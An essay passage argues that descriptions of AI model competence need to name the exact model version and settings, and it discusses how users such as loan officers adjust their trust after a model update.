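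Users of language models have even less protection. The two Gemini 4 models come from the same company and generation, yet one guesses nearly three times as often as the other when it lacks the answer. The effort setting also matters, so Artificial Analysis reports it. A description of a model's competence should therefore name the exact version and settings, and the provider should repeat the tests whenever either changes.

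Parts of a description may last longer than its figures. Loan officers can still see whether a credit history is long or short, so the bank can keep those classes and measure the new model on them. The bank must also look for new weaknesses, because the new model may fail on a group the guide never mentioned. Getting officers to give up the old rule may be harder. Careful teaching helped the StarCraft players correct false beliefs about the AI, but some still rejected explanations they had understood. Officers may hold on to their rule more firmly, because it was right until the update and years of good results had confirmed it.
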